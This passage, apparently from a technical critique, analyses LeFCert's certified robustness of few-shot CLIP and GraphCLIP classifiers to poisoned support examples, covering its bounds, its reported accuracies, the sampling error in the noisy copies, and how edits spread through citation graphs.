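Suppose neighbouring values differ by 0.04 in the sorted list of distances to the test image and by 0.01 in the sorted list of distances to the class name. An attacker who alters four rival examples can then lower the rival's score to $0.28+25\times0.68\times0.78=13.54$, which is still above the true class's 13.36. Every other split of the four alterations leaves a larger gap, so LeFCert certifies the prediction for $T=4$. FCert uses only the image distances. Three alterations can lower the rival's distance from 0.60 to 0.36, below the true class's 0.40, so FCert can certify only $T=2$.

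LeFCert may withstand more poisoning than it can certify, because Lai and colleagues bound the image distances and the name distances separately, while the attacker has to shift both with the same pictures. To reach the lower bound for a rival class, each altered picture needs an embedding close to both the test image and the rival's name, and there may be no such picture, because the test image itself matches that name poorly.

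### Results on images

The table compares the two methods on 5-way 10-shot tasks with CLIP. All figures are certified accuracies for group attacks.

| Images and method | No poisoning | $T=1$ | $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% |
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Birds, FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% |
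| Birds, LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% |

At $T=5$, half of a class, both methods fall to zero on all three collections.

Each figure comes from 50 test images, so 96% means 48 images were correctly classified and certified, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 99%. The interval for FCert's 72% on CIFAR-FS is about 58% to 83%, so the improvement there is probably real. On the bird images at $T=3$, the two methods' intervals overlap, but the comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests if both methods classified the same images. Without poisoning, the class names did not improve accuracy on the bird images.

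In Lai and colleagues' second experiment, with 100 test images per class and four of the 50 examples poisoned, LeFCert's certified accuracy was 90% on CIFAR-FS and 71% on *tiered*ImageNet, compared with 37% and 49% for FCert. These figures are more precise than those in the table, but each describes a single draw of five classes. Lai and colleagues also found that LeFCert's lead over FCert grew with more classes and with more examples per class. LeFCert needed little extra computation, taking 2.13 seconds for ten CIFAR-FS tasks compared with 1.88 seconds for FCert.

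Lai and colleagues also illustrate an attack on a photograph of a Great Dane. They moved the embeddings of three Great Dane examples away from the photograph and those of three long-horned beetles towards it. This changed the undefended classifier's prediction to "beetle" but did not change LeFCert's. LeFCert's certificate could not have guaranteed this result, because six alterations in a single class would have exceeded its limit.

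### How much do the names count?

In the worked example, the class names contribute about 84% of the true class's lead, because the text term separates the two classes by 1.08 and the image term by 0.20. The text term makes up 97% of the true class's score, but much of that is common to both classes and so doesn't affect the prediction.

These proportions come from assumed similarities, but any realistic values give the text a large role. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the average similarity is about 0.3 between two images and near zero between an image and a caption. Those averages include unrelated pairs. With them, the text term would be 25 and the image term 1.4. At the similarities in the example, a difference of 0.011 between the two class names offsets a difference of 0.10 between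 the two sets of examples. The names and examples would contribute equally if $\lambda$ were about 4.6.

The balance between names and examples that gives the best accuracy on clean data can be quite different. When Bensaid and colleagues averaged class names with example images, CLIP did best when each name counted as much as four images. At that weight, with ten examples per class and the same similarities, the names would contribute 19% of the lead.

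The balance in LeFCert also depends on how many distances it discards, because the image term is a sum while $\bar q^{\,c}$ is an average. If LeFCert discarded nothing in the ten-shot example, the image term would include ten distances per class instead of two and would separate the classes almost as much as the text term does. Lai and colleagues found that discarding as many distances as possible worked best. Some of that benefit may come from giving the names more weight.

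They also found that setting $\lambda$ to zero considerably lowered both clean and certified accuracy, but that its exact value otherwise made little difference. We would expect this if the class names already determined most of the labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, similarly describes training a few-shot classifier with a penalty for moving away from the zero-shot one. Tuning often made the penalty so strong that the result was just the zero-shot classifier.

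### The missing comparison

LeFCert does better with the class names than without them (setting $\lambda$ to zero). Lai and colleagues' tables don't include a zero-shot classifier, which uses only the names, so they don't show whether LeFCert does better than the names alone. Adding one would have taken little extra computation, since LeFCert already computes the distance from every test image to every class name. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* compares names, examples and both together on 5-way CIFAR-FS tasks, but without poisoning.

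We can estimate the missing row from zero-shot accuracy on complete collections. Suppose that CLIP ranks the true class first among all classes for a share $a$ of the images, and that for the others $r$ of the $n$ wrong classes rank above it. In a 5-way task with four randomly chosen rivals, an image from the second group comes out right if none of those $r$ classes is present. The expected accuracy is

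$$a+(1-a)\,\binom{n-r}{4}\Big/\binom{n}{4}.$$

*Continual Learning in Open-vocabulary Classification with Complementary Memory Systems* (2023) reports zero-shot accuracies of 62.3% on CIFAR-100, the source of CIFAR-FS, and 59.7% on ImageNet. *A streamlined Approach to Multimodal Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning for Fine-Grained Datasets* (2024) reports 44.4% on the 200 bird species. The typical value of $r$ is unknown, so the table includes three values.

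| Images | Names alone, $r=2$ | Names alone, $r=5$ | Names alone, $r=10$ | LeFCert, $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 97% | 93% | 87% | 96% |
| *tiered*ImageNet | 98% | 95% | 91% | 92% |
| Birds | 98% | 95% | 90% | 84% |

The calculation for *tiered*ImageNet is pessimistic because it places all the confusable classes among the 160 used for testing. Lai and colleagues may also have used a different version of CLIP, so gaps of a few points mean little.

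*RAFIC* (Lin, Miao and Ziai, 2023) tested a large version of CLIP on 10-way bird classification. Zero-shot classification, which uses only the class names, was more than 96% accurate. None of the few-shot methods did better, even with one example per class and up to 50 additional images retrieved from the web. Ten classes are harder to tell apart than five, so this result makes it more likely that zero-shot classification would beat LeFCert's 84% on birds.

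Much of LeFCert's advantage over FCert may therefore come from zero-shot accuracy. With three poisoned examples, classifying by the names alone would probably beat LeFCert's certified accuracy on birds and roughly match it on the other two collections. With five, it would do far better on all three, because LeFCert's certified accuracy is then zero. LeFCert's guarantee is most valuable on tasks where the examples improve accuracy a lot over the names alone, and these experiments don't show that they do so on any of the three collections.

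### A weight that runs backwards

Lai and colleagues intended a class name to count for more when the class's examples lie close to it, because they considered such a name more reliable. They first write the score with similarities, weighting the test image's similarity to the name by $\lambda$ times the average similarity between the examples and the name. They then replace similarities with distances, because non-negative values make the bounds easier to derive. This reverses the weighting, so a name counts for more when the examples lie far from it.

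If the examples have a similarity of 0.30 to their class name, the name's weight is $25\times0.30=7.5$ in the version with similarities and $25\times0.70=17.5$ in the version with distances. At a similarity of 0.20, the weights are 5 and 20. With distances, the name therefore counts for less when the examples are close to it. The weight also adapts much less, changing by only 14% between these two cases, compared with 33% in the version with similarities.

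The weight can even produce an answer that neither the names nor the examples support. Suppose that dog pictures typically have a similarity of 0.30 to "dog", while cat pictures have only 0.24 to "cat". A test image of a cat has a similarity of 0.24 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog". Its average similarity is 0.80 to the cat examples and 0.70 to the dog examples. Zero-shot classification and FCert would both answer "cat". LeFCert gives

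$$\text{cat: } 0.40+25\times0.76\times0.76=14.84,\qquad \text{dog: } 0.60+25\times0.70\times0.80=14.60,$$

and answers "dog". LeFCert's clean accuracy of 96% to 98% suggests that this seldom happened in the tests, but it may be more common when some class names fit their images much better than others.

The attacker can also influence the text term through the weight. The support set can't change the class name, but it does determine $\bar q^{\,c}$. In the earlier example with four altered rival examples, the rival's score fell by 1.10, and 0.78 of that came from the change in its weight. Since $\bar q^{\,c}$ doesn't depend on the test image, the attacker doesn't need that image to attack the weight. Adding rival pictures that match their class name unusually well would lower the rival's score for every test image. LeFCert's certificate accounts for this, but its guarantee is smaller as a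 result. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it also increases the effect of the altered weight.

A constant weight would prevent attackers from exploiting it this way. Four altered rival examples reduce the true class's lead from 1.28 to 0.18 with LeFCert's weight, but would reduce it only to 0.96 if the weight stayed at 18, its value before the attack.

It might also allow guarantees when more than half of a class's examples are poisoned. The limit of half applies to classifiers that learn what their labels mean only from examples, and class names supply that meaning separately. LeFCert still fails at $T=5$ because one altered example can then enter the average of the name distances, and the bound has to allow for an embedding that coincides with the class name's. The embeddings of ordinary photographs are much farther away. In the example, the rival's lower bound drops to about 6.7,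 roughly half the true class's score.

Suppose instead that the weight is fixed at 18 and image distances are capped at 0.5. The image term then stays between 0 and 1, however many examples the attacker alters. The text term separates the two classes by 1.08, so the prediction would be safe even if all 50 examples were poisoned. Test images whose similarities to the two names differ by less than about 0.056 would get only a limited guarantee. There seems to be no published test of such a rule, and it would have to beat zero-shot classification to be worth using.

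### Where do names protect least?

Class names offer little protection if CLIP can't use them to tell the classes apart, as with models of aircraft. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) reports that zero-shot CLIP identifies the aircraft model correctly 17.1% of the time, and that an adapter trained on 16 examples per class raises this to 33.4%. In Lin and colleagues' 10-way tasks, ProtoNet was more accurate than classification by name on aircraft but not on birds. They suggest that CLIP has seen more photographs of rare birds with detailed descriptions, and that variants of an aircraft are harder to distinguish by eye. If so, names can help even with closely related classes, provided that captions on the web distinguish between them.

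Fuller text may help with some fine-grained classes. *Simple Semantic-Aided Few-Shot Learning* (2023) found that a richer description of a bird species worked better than a sentence containing only its name. A user who writes the descriptions, or takes them from a reliable reference work, doesn't give an attacker any new access. Ambiguous names such as "crane" are easier to fix, since "a photo of a crane, a type of bird" rules out the machine.

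New classes are the hardest case, because no wording of the class name helps if CLIP never learned what the words refer to. When Kravets and colleagues weakened CLIP's knowledge of dog breeds, its zero-shot accuracy fell below 1%. With 16 examples per breed, CoOp reached only 4.6%, while SEPRES, the best of the 14 methods they compared, reached 60.3%. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from the examples, which an attacker may be able to alter.

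A heavy text weight would do harm in such a task even without an attacker. If the names carry no information, the test image may by chance be 0.03 closer to the wrong name. With a weight of 18, this adds 0.54 to the true class's score relative to the rival's, more than the 0.20 by which the support examples separate the classes in the worked example. The user would need some labelled images from a trusted source to find out whether $\lambda=25$ is too high, and could use the same images as support examples.

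## Do the guarantees improve if the attacker is more limited?

LeFCert's guarantee covers an attacker who can replace $T$ support examples with any pictures and prepare a new poisoned set for every test image. Many real attackers are more limited. An attacker who wants to avoid notice can change each picture only slightly, and one who wants to fool a classifier on many test images has to use a single poisoned set for all of them. Lai and colleagues extended LeFCert to both cases.

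### How averaging over noise holds an embedding in place

A small change to a picture can move its CLIP embedding a long way, which is what makes feature collision possible. A limit on pixel changes therefore only helps a proof if something also limits how far the embedding moves in response. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, found such a limit. They make many copies of a picture, add different random noise to each, and average the embeddings:

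$$E_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[E(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ contains an independent Gaussian number for every colour value in the picture, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. If the encoder always outputs vectors of length one, then

$$\lVert E_\sigma(x')-E_\sigma(x)\rVert_2\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 .$$

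The proof bounds how fast the average changes when the picture moves in a unit direction $v$. That rate is the average of $E(x+\varepsilon)\,(\varepsilon^\top v)/\sigma^2$. Since every embedding has length one, the rate can't exceed the average of $|\varepsilon^\top v|/\sigma^2$. The product $\varepsilon^\top v$ is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, and its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The rate is therefore at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, which doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the design of the encoder.

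At $\sigma=1.0$ the constant is about 0.80, so a change of length 0.1 moves the averaged embedding by at most 0.08. The same bound follows from comparing the distributions of noisy copies of the original and altered pictures, which overlap by 96%. Only the remaining 4% can make the averages differ, and two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, which again gives 0.08.

Pautov and colleagues used the bound to protect ProtoNet against altered test images. Lai and colleagues apply it to the support examples.

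### LeFCert-L and LeFCert-LD

LeFCert-L replaces CLIP's embeddings with averages over 1,000 noisy copies and measures Euclidean distances. The attacker may alter $T$ examples, each by a change of length at most $r=0.1$. An altered example's distances to the test image and to the class name then each change by at most 0.08. LeFCert-L finds the highest score that an attacker could give a class by trying every choice of altered examples (252 choices for five out of ten), adding 0.08 to their distances, sorting and trimming again, and keeping the highest score.

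With this limit, the guarantee can still hold when the attacker alters more than half of a class's examples. Suppose the true class has a typical similarity of 0.80 to the test image and a rival class has 0.70, so their Euclidean distances from the image are 0.63 and 0.77. If the attacker alters all ten examples of the true class, its typical distance rises only to 0.71, which is still below the rival's 0.77, so the prediction does not change. To change it, the attacker would have to alter examples of both classes.

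The guarantee covers only clean-label poisoning. An attacker who can falsify labels can put a picture into the wrong class, where its distance can differ by far more than 0.08 from that of the example it replaces.

The noise itself degrades the images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise at $\sigma=1.0$ has a standard deviation as large as the full range from black to white. LeFCert-LD therefore passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, before CLIP encodes it. The bound still holds because it applies to any function that outputs vectors of length one, including a denoiser followed by CLIP.

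The table gives certified accuracy on 5-way 10-shot tasks. LeFCert's row is for an attacker who can change the $T$ examples in any way, and the other two rows are for an attacker limited to changes of length 0.1 or less.

| Images and method | No poisoning | $T=1$ | $T=3$ | $T=5$ | $T=7$ | $T=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert-L | 76% | 70% | 44% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
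| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert-LD | 68% | 52% | 38% | 24% | 6% | 2% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, LeFCert-L | 84% | 66% | 42% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, LeFCert-LD | 96% | 94% | 74% | 62% | 48% | 28% |
| Birds, LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Birds, LeFCert-L | 80% | 70% | 48% | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| Birds, LeFCert-LD | 90% | 80% | 70% | 54% | 28% | 22% |

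At $T=1$ and $T=3$, plain LeFCert does better than both variants on all three datasets, even though it guards against a much stronger attacker. A guarantee against arbitrary changes also covers small ones, so a user who expects up to three poisoned examples has no reason to add noise.

From $T=5$ the variants are ahead. Lai and colleagues present LeFCert-LD's 48% on *tiered*ImageNet at $T=7$ as a win over baselines that score zero, although those baselines face an attacker who can replace seven pictures outright and LeFCert-LD faces one who can alter them only slightly. The 48% is 24 of 50 test images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 63%. Zero-shot classification is probably about 90% accurate or better on these tasks, whatever $T$ is.

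On CIFAR-FS, denoising lowered accuracy except under heavy poisoning. Clean accuracy was 68% with denoising and 76% without it. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so strong noise may leave too little information for the diffusion model to reconstruct them. Lai and colleagues also had to train their own diffusion model because no ready-made one existed for this dataset.

Denoising also takes a lot of computing time on larger pictures:

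| Method | CIFAR-FS | *tiered*ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeFCert | 2.1 s | 5.5 s | 4.1 s |
| LeFCert-L | 18.7 s | 51.3 s | 20.1 s |
| LeFCert-LD | 42.5 s | 3,678 s | 3,717 s |

The heading of Lai and colleagues' table describes these as times for ten tasks with five test images each, but their text gives the *tiered*ImageNet figures for the two variants as times per task. Labelling therefore takes an hour for either 50 images or five, which is slow in both cases.

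### How small is a change of 0.1?

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every value changes by 8/255, a common limit for invisible changes, the length is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2,$$

which is about 120 times the certified radius. Within a length of 0.1, an attacker could change just ten of the 150,528 values by 8/255 each, or 650 of them by a single step of 1/255.

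Lai and colleagues don't state their pixel scale. A scale from 0 to 1 is the most favourable assumption, because 0.1 is an even smaller share of the other common scales, which are wider. On a scale from −1 to 1, for instance, the same change has a length of 24.

Published attacks use far larger changes than the radius allows. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10's small pictures with changes of up to 16/255 per value, or with lengths of 3.5 to 6.5. The table converts several published limits to lengths on the scale from 0 to 1. The picture sizes for Shafahi and colleagues and Oldewage and colleagues are assumptions.

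| Attack | Limit per value | Picture size | Greatest length | Multiple of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, tightest limit | 2/255 | 224 × 224 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Hong and colleagues | 16/255 | 32 × 32 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Xu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | 8/255 | 84 × 84 | 4.6 | 46 |
| Oldewage and colleagues, main tests | 5% of the range | 84 × 84 | 7.3 | 73 |

These are upper limits, since an attack may leave some values unchanged. But even at 2/255, an attacker exceeds the certified radius by changing about 160 values. The guarantee doesn't cover the feature collisions that Wang and colleagues ran, because their attack has no fixed limit on the change.

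A larger radius would need much stronger noise. With $\sigma=1.0$, the bound on how far an embedding can move reaches 2 when the change to the image has length 2.5. Two embeddings of length one are never more than 2 apart, so the bound then rules nothing out. To limit the movement to 0.08 when every pixel value changes by 8/255, the user would need $\sigma\approx 120$. That noise is 120 times as strong as the difference between black and white and would destroy the picture. LeFCert-LD's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the invisible attacks that motivated it.

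### Larger changes may still fail

Hong and colleagues found that denoising works beyond what its proof covers. They add noise to every training picture, remove it with a diffusion model and train a classifier on the result. For the guarantee, they have to repeat this many times and take a majority vote among the classifiers. On CIFAR-10 they trained 10,000 networks, which took 1.7 days on one graphics processor. This gave a certified radius of around 0.1, which they define as a limit on the sum of the changes to all pictures, whereas Lai and colleagues allow 0.1 for each altered example.

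In practice, denoising once and training one network was enough to stop attacks with changes dozens of times larger. In the tests closest to few-shot CLIP, the victim fine-tuned a pre-trained network that the attacker knew. With changes limited by length, feature collision succeeded 99% of the time without the defence and never when the defence used light noise ($\sigma=0.1$). Bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 4%. Accuracy was 93.3% with the defence and about 93.6% without it.

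Denoising worked less well when the victim trained a network from scratch. Gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time with the same light noise, down from 71%. Stronger noise ($\sigma=0.25$) cut this to 10% but reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 72.3%.

Hong and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gap between the guarantees and the test results. Current attacks may be far from the best possible, or a more careful analysis might prove a larger radius. The first reason seems at least partly right, because the attackers in these tests didn't account for the denoising when they prepared their pictures. As with the autoencoder filter, an attacker who knows about the denoising could search for changes that survive it.

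A few-shot user could still denoise each support picture once. For 50 pictures, this takes 50 passes through the diffusion model, while LeFCert-LD needs about 55,000 for one task with five test images. The user gives up the guarantee, but it covered very little anyway. No one seems to have published a test of this on a support set for CLIP, and denoising may blur details that help tell bird species apart.

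### Are a thousand noisy copies enough?

The bound of 0.08 applies to the exact average over all possible noise. LeFCert-L estimates that average from $n=1{,}000$ noisy copies, so the estimate has an error of its own. Lai and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one. With a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the error in a distance is at most

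$$t=2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

The LeFCert paper doesn't give the confidence level behind its results. At 99.9%, the level Pautov and colleagues use, $t$ is about 0.12, one and a half times the movement that LeFCert-L is meant to certify. Even at 95%, it is 0.086.

The sampling error also affects more distances than the attacker does, because the attacker moves only the altered examples, while every distance is an estimate, even for clean examples. In the example above, the typical distances were 0.63 for the true class and 0.77 for the rival. With an uncertainty of 0.12 in each, the true class could be at 0.75 and the rival at 0.65, so the user couldn't be sure which class is nearer even without an attacker.

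Lai and colleagues derive this error in an appendix, but their printed procedure for LeFCert-L widens the distances by 0.08 and leaves the error out. If their experiments followed that procedure, the certified accuracies for LeFCert-L and LeFCert-LD are estimates of what a proof would give with unlimited samples.

The formula has a further problem. Hoeffding's inequality is about an average of separate numbers, whereas LeFCert-L first averages the embeddings and then measures one distance between the averages. Pautov and colleagues warn about a closely related mistake, since the average of an estimated distance is generally larger than the distance from the exact average. They avoid it by drawing two independent sets of noisy copies. If $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ are the two averages and $c$ is a class prototype, the dot product

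$$(\hat g_1-c)^\top(\hat g_2-c)$$

has exactly the right expected value, $\lVert E_\sigma(x)-c\rVert_2^2$, because the errors in the two averages are independent and cancel out on average.

For LeFCert-L, an inequality for averages of vectors would work instead. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the error in each embedding by 0.15 at 99.9% confidence, and the distance between a support example and the test image involves two embeddings. The typical error is much smaller, at most $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.03$ per embedding. The reported figures may therefore be close to the true values, but a certificate must also hold when the error is unusually large.

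More copies would fix this but take longer to run. Lai and colleagues' formula requires about 2,400 copies to bring the error down to 0.08 and about 152,000 to bring it down to 0.01. If the running time grows in proportion, 152,000 copies would increase LeFCert-L's time on *tiered*ImageNet from 51 seconds to about two hours and LeFCert-LD's from one hour to more than six days. Pautov and colleagues limit the computation by starting with 1,000 copies and adding more only until they can tell which prototype is nearest. If 500,000 aren't enough, the classifier gives no answer, which happened for 1.2% to 3.8% of the test images. They used a network with four convolutional layers, which takes much less computation to run than CLIP.

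### One poisoned set for many test images

The second limit needs no assumption about how much the attacker can change an image. FCert and LeFCert check each test image separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of $T$ alterations for each one. In reality, the user builds one classifier from one support set, so the same alterations apply to every test image.

Suppose a user has 60 test images of dogs and 40 of cats, and $T=2$. An attacker can change the prediction for any dog image by altering two dog examples, and for any cat image by altering two cat examples. If each prediction is checked separately, none of the 100 can be guaranteed. But the attacker can't alter two examples of each class, so at least 40 predictions will stay the same.

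LeFCert-C (C for collective) considers every way to divide up to $T$ alterations among the classes, which makes 126 allocations for $T=4$ and five classes. For each allocation, it uses LeFCert's upper and lower bounds on the scores to count the test images for which another class could outscore the predicted one. The highest count is the most predictions the attacker can change, and the remaining predictions are certified as a group.

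The table adds LeFCert-C to the results of Lai and colleagues' experiment with 100 test images per class.

| Images and method | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=3$ | $T=4$ | $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert | 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert-C | 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 0% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, LeFCert | 96% | 93% | 85% | 71% | 0% |
| *tiered*ImageNet, LeFCert-C | 97% | 95% | 91% | 85% | 0% |

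LeFCert-C can never do worse than LeFCert, because an image that is safe under every division of the budget never enters the count. The gain is substantial where LeFCert leaves many images uncertified. On *tiered*ImageNet at $T=4$, for example, LeFCert-C cuts the uncertified share from 29% to 15%. It also runs quickly, taking about 6 seconds on each collection (LeFCert took less than 3) and under 25 seconds with 20 examples per class.

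The algorithm as Lai and colleagues print it can allow a rival class more alterations than the attacker made to that class. For example, if the attacker alters one dog example, one cat example and two horse examples, then for a test image that the classifier labels "dog", the algorithm should allow one alteration for the cat class and two for the horse class. The printed condition allows each of them all three remaining alterations. Extra alterations can only lower a rival's lowest possible score, so this doesn't invalidate the guarantees, but the algorithm may fail to certify some safe predictions. If the experiments used the printed condition, a corrected version might certify more images.

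A collective guarantee is weaker than it may look for a user who cares about particular images, because it gives the number of predictions that will survive but not which ones. It also holds only for the batch of test images used in the calculation. An attacker with a single target can still use every poisoned example against it, so LeFCert's separate check of each image is the right one in that case. The collective guarantee may also add little against a seller who uploads 100 similar photographs of one banned product, since the same poisoned examples could work for all of them. LeFCert-C helps most against an attacker who wants to cause errors across many classes.

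Even LeFCert-C assumes a stronger attacker than is possible. It fixes how many examples of each class the attacker alters, but within a class it lets the attacker choose different examples, and give them different embeddings, for every test image. That is why it also drops to zero at $T=5$. With five altered cat examples, the bound allows the same altered example to coincide with both a dog test image and a horse test image, which no single picture can do. A certificate that took this into account might still give guarantees when more than half of a class is altered, without any limit on how much the pictures change.

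## What changes when the examples are nodes in a graph?

A text-attributed graph is a network in which every node has text attached. In Cora, a standard test collection, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers with their titles and abstracts, and the 5,429 links are citations between them. The task is to sort the papers into seven fields, such as neural networks, reinforcement learning and theory. CiteSeer is a similar collection of 3,186 papers in six fields. Products in online shops can also form such a graph, with links between those that customers often buy together.

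Altering one photograph in a support set leaves the others unchanged, but altering one node in a graph can also affect the encodings of its neighbours, because GraphCLIP encodes each node together with the nodes around it.

### How GraphCLIP labels a paper

CLIP's developers could collect captions from the web, but graphs don't come with captions, so *GraphCLIP* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write them. The method extracts a small subgraph around each node using a random walk that follows links from node to node and sometimes jumps back to the start. Qwen2-72B, an open language model, received the subgraph's texts and links and wrote a summary of the central node and the themes it shares with its neighbours. Contrastive training brought the embedding of each subgraph close to that of its summary. Replacing the summaries with each node's own text reduced accuracy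 without labelled examples from 67.3% to 58.9% on Cora.

The graph encoder starts from a text embedding of every node in the subgraph. A transformer lets the nodes influence one another, and the average of its outputs is the embedding of the central node:

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j(X,A).$$

Here $X$ contains the text embeddings of the $n$ nodes, $A$ records the links between them, and $g_j$ is the transformer's output for node $j$. For zero-shot classification, the user compares $f$ with the embeddings of sentences such as "This paper belongs to theory". This method gave the 67.3% on Cora and 63.1% on CiteSeer, neither of which was in the pre-training data.

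With a few labelled papers, the user can tune a prompt. GraphCLIP's prompt is a single vector that the user adds to the text embedding of every node, whereas CoOp's prompt changes the class sentences. Both encoders and the embeddings of the class names stay frozen. Poisoned support papers can still corrupt the vector, which then affects every paper the user classifies. The user can also skip the tuning and apply ProtoNet or FCert directly to the embeddings.

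### Text, links and new nodes

An attacker can rewrite a node's text, add or remove links, or add whole nodes. How easy this is depends on the graph. In two of the shop graphs that Zhu and colleagues used, a product's text is the customer review with the most votes, so an attacker can control that text by writing a popular review or buying votes for one. In their Reddit graph, two users are linked when they reply to each other.

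In a citation network, authors control their own abstracts and reference lists but not those of others. An author can still add a node and a link to a support paper's neighbourhood by posting a new paper that cites it, if the user treats citations as links in both directions.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, point out that text is usually easier to edit than links. *TrustGLM* (2025) finds that, among graph models that use large language models, those relying more on text tend to be easier to fool with altered text. GraphCLIP is hard to place among them because all its node features come from text, but it averages over many nodes, which should dilute an edit to any one of them.

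### One edit, several examples

This example uses invented numbers to show how far an edit can spread. A task has two classes, neural networks and theory, with five support papers each. Every abstract has a score from 0 (purely neural networks) to 1 (purely theory). To keep the arithmetic simple, a paper's embedding is the average score of the five papers in its subgraph, and the distance between two papers is the difference between their embeddings. The neural-network support papers all have embeddings of 0.2, the theory support papers all have embeddings of 0.7, and the test paper, which is about neural networks, has an embedding of 0.4.

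FCert discards the two smallest and two largest distances in each class and compares the remaining ones, which are 0.2 for neural networks and 0.3 for theory. It therefore predicts neural networks, which is correct. Since all five distances within a class are equal, FCert also certifies this prediction for $T=2$, the largest $T$ it can certify with five examples per class.

Suppose a much-cited survey of neural networks has a score of 0 and lies in the subgraphs of the test paper and of three neural-network examples. An attacker rewrites the survey's abstract so that its score becomes 1, which raises every average that includes it by 0.2. The table also shows the effect of this edit if the survey were in fewer subgraphs, and the effect of a similar edit to a theory paper.

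| Edit | Distance to neural networks | Distance to theory | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 | Neural networks |
| Survey in the test paper's subgraph and three neural-network examples | 0.2 | 0.1 | Theory |
| Survey in the test paper's subgraph only | 0.4 | 0.1 | Theory |
| Survey in three neural-network examples only | 0.0 | 0.3 | Neural networks |
| Theory paper in three theory examples only, score lowered from 1 to 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Theory |

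When the survey is in both places, the test paper and three examples of its own class move together, so the distance between them doesn't change. The label changes because the test paper has moved towards the theory examples, which stayed where they were. Zero-shot classification would also fail, because if the class names are at 0 and 1, the test paper moves from 0.4 to 0.6 and ends up closer to "theory". Edits to the test paper's neighbourhood can therefore mislead a zero-shot classifier, even though a poisoned support set can't.

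In the last row, the attacker leaves the test paper alone and rewrites one other abstract, which need not belong to a support paper. This moves three theory examples from 0.7 to 0.5 and changes a prediction that FCert had certified against two altered examples. FCert's proof is still correct, because three examples changed.

A single paper usually contributes less than a fifth of a GraphCLIP embedding. Lai and colleagues sample papers up to three links away with a 32-step walk, so a subgraph can hold up to 33 papers. A plain average of 33 papers would give each one a weight of 3%, but the transformer could give one paper more or less influence than that.

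Overlaps between subgraphs are probably common in a graph as small as Cora. Fifty subgraphs of 33 papers each would have 1,650 places, and Cora has only 2,708 papers. A paper in Cora has four links on average. If no paper were reached by more than one route, it would have $4+12+36=52$ papers within three links, including about one of the 50 support papers. On the same assumption, a paper with 100 links would have about 1,300 papers within three links, nearly half of Cora, including about 24 support papers. The number of affected examples would be lower in practice, because some papers are reached by several routes and the walk samples only part of each neighbourhood. However, random walks also tend to pass through well-connected nodes.

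### What does a certificate for four examples cover?

Lai and colleagues use the same threat model for graphs as for images, with $T$ altered support examples and an unaltered test input. On a graph, this model allows any edits that change at most $T$ support embeddings and don't affect the test paper, but it doesn't specify the number of edits.

Users could work this out for edits to text, because they have the graph. For every node $v$, let $m(v)$ be the number of support subgraphs that contain it. An attacker who rewrites the texts of $B$ nodes changes at most

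$$m(v_1)+m(v_2)+\dots+m(v_B)$$

support embeddings, where $v_1,\dots,v_B$ are the nodes with the highest counts. If this sum is 4 or less, a certificate for $T=4$ covers the attack, provided that none of the edited nodes is in the test paper's subgraph. A single hub that lies in five support subgraphs is enough to exceed the limit.

The effects of new links are harder to count, because a link can bring more papers into a subgraph and change the random walk's route. A new node that links to a hub can affect many of the subgraphs that contain the hub. The user could choose support papers whose subgraphs don't overlap, which should be much easier in ogbn-ArXiv, with its 169,343 papers, than in Cora. That would limit the damage to the support set but wouldn't protect the test paper.

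### LeFCert on Cora and CiteSeer

Lai and colleagues tested LeFCert on GraphCLIP embeddings in 5-way 10-shot tasks. LeFCert adds the class names to FCert's trimmed distances. The table gives certified accuracy, where $T$ is the total number of altered support embeddings.

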